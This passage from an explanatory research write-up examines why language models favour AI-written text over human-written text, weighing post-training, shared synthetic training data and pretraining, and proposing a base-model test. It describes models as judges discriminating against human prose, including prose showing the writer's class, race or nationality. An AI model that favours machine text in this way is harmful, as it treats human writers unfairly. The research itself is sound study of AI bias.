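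However, all the models in the product experiment were fully trained assistants, so the results can't show when they acquired the preference. Post-training doesn't seem to be enough by itself to produce it. In the 2024 version, the small chat model Qwen1.5-4B chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 53% to 56% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family chose them 82% to 84% of the time. The small model may have lacked the preference, or it may have been unable to do the task.

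Shared synthetic data could have the same effect, since many developers train on answers from the same few models. GPT-4's text would then be popular with other models because so many of them learned from it. The preference leakage experiments show that judges can favour text from models trained on the judges' answers, but not whether those models come to favour the judges' text. People also chose GPT-4's text more often than GPT-3.5's for all three kinds of item, though only by a point for films, so its popularity may reflect better writing. GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries, which it can't have learned to do from DeepSeek-V3's text because GPT-4o came out seven months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 could have learned from GPT models, or both could have learned from similar data.

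Pretraining may already create some of the preference. One base model that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested favoured an assistant's answers even more than the gold judges did. Laurito and colleagues suggest that a model may also pick up social prejudice in pretraining and rate human prose lower when it shows signs of the writer's class, race or nationality. Model-written prose mostly lacks such signs, so the model would prefer it even if it had no special appeal of its own.

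Researchers could test these explanations by giving the base version of Llama 3.1 70B the same choices between product descriptions as the assistant, after checking that it can reliably pick a sensible description over a scrambled one. If the base model chose model-written descriptions about as often as the assistant, that would suggest the preference comes from pretraining, while a rate near the 36% for people would suggest post-training.
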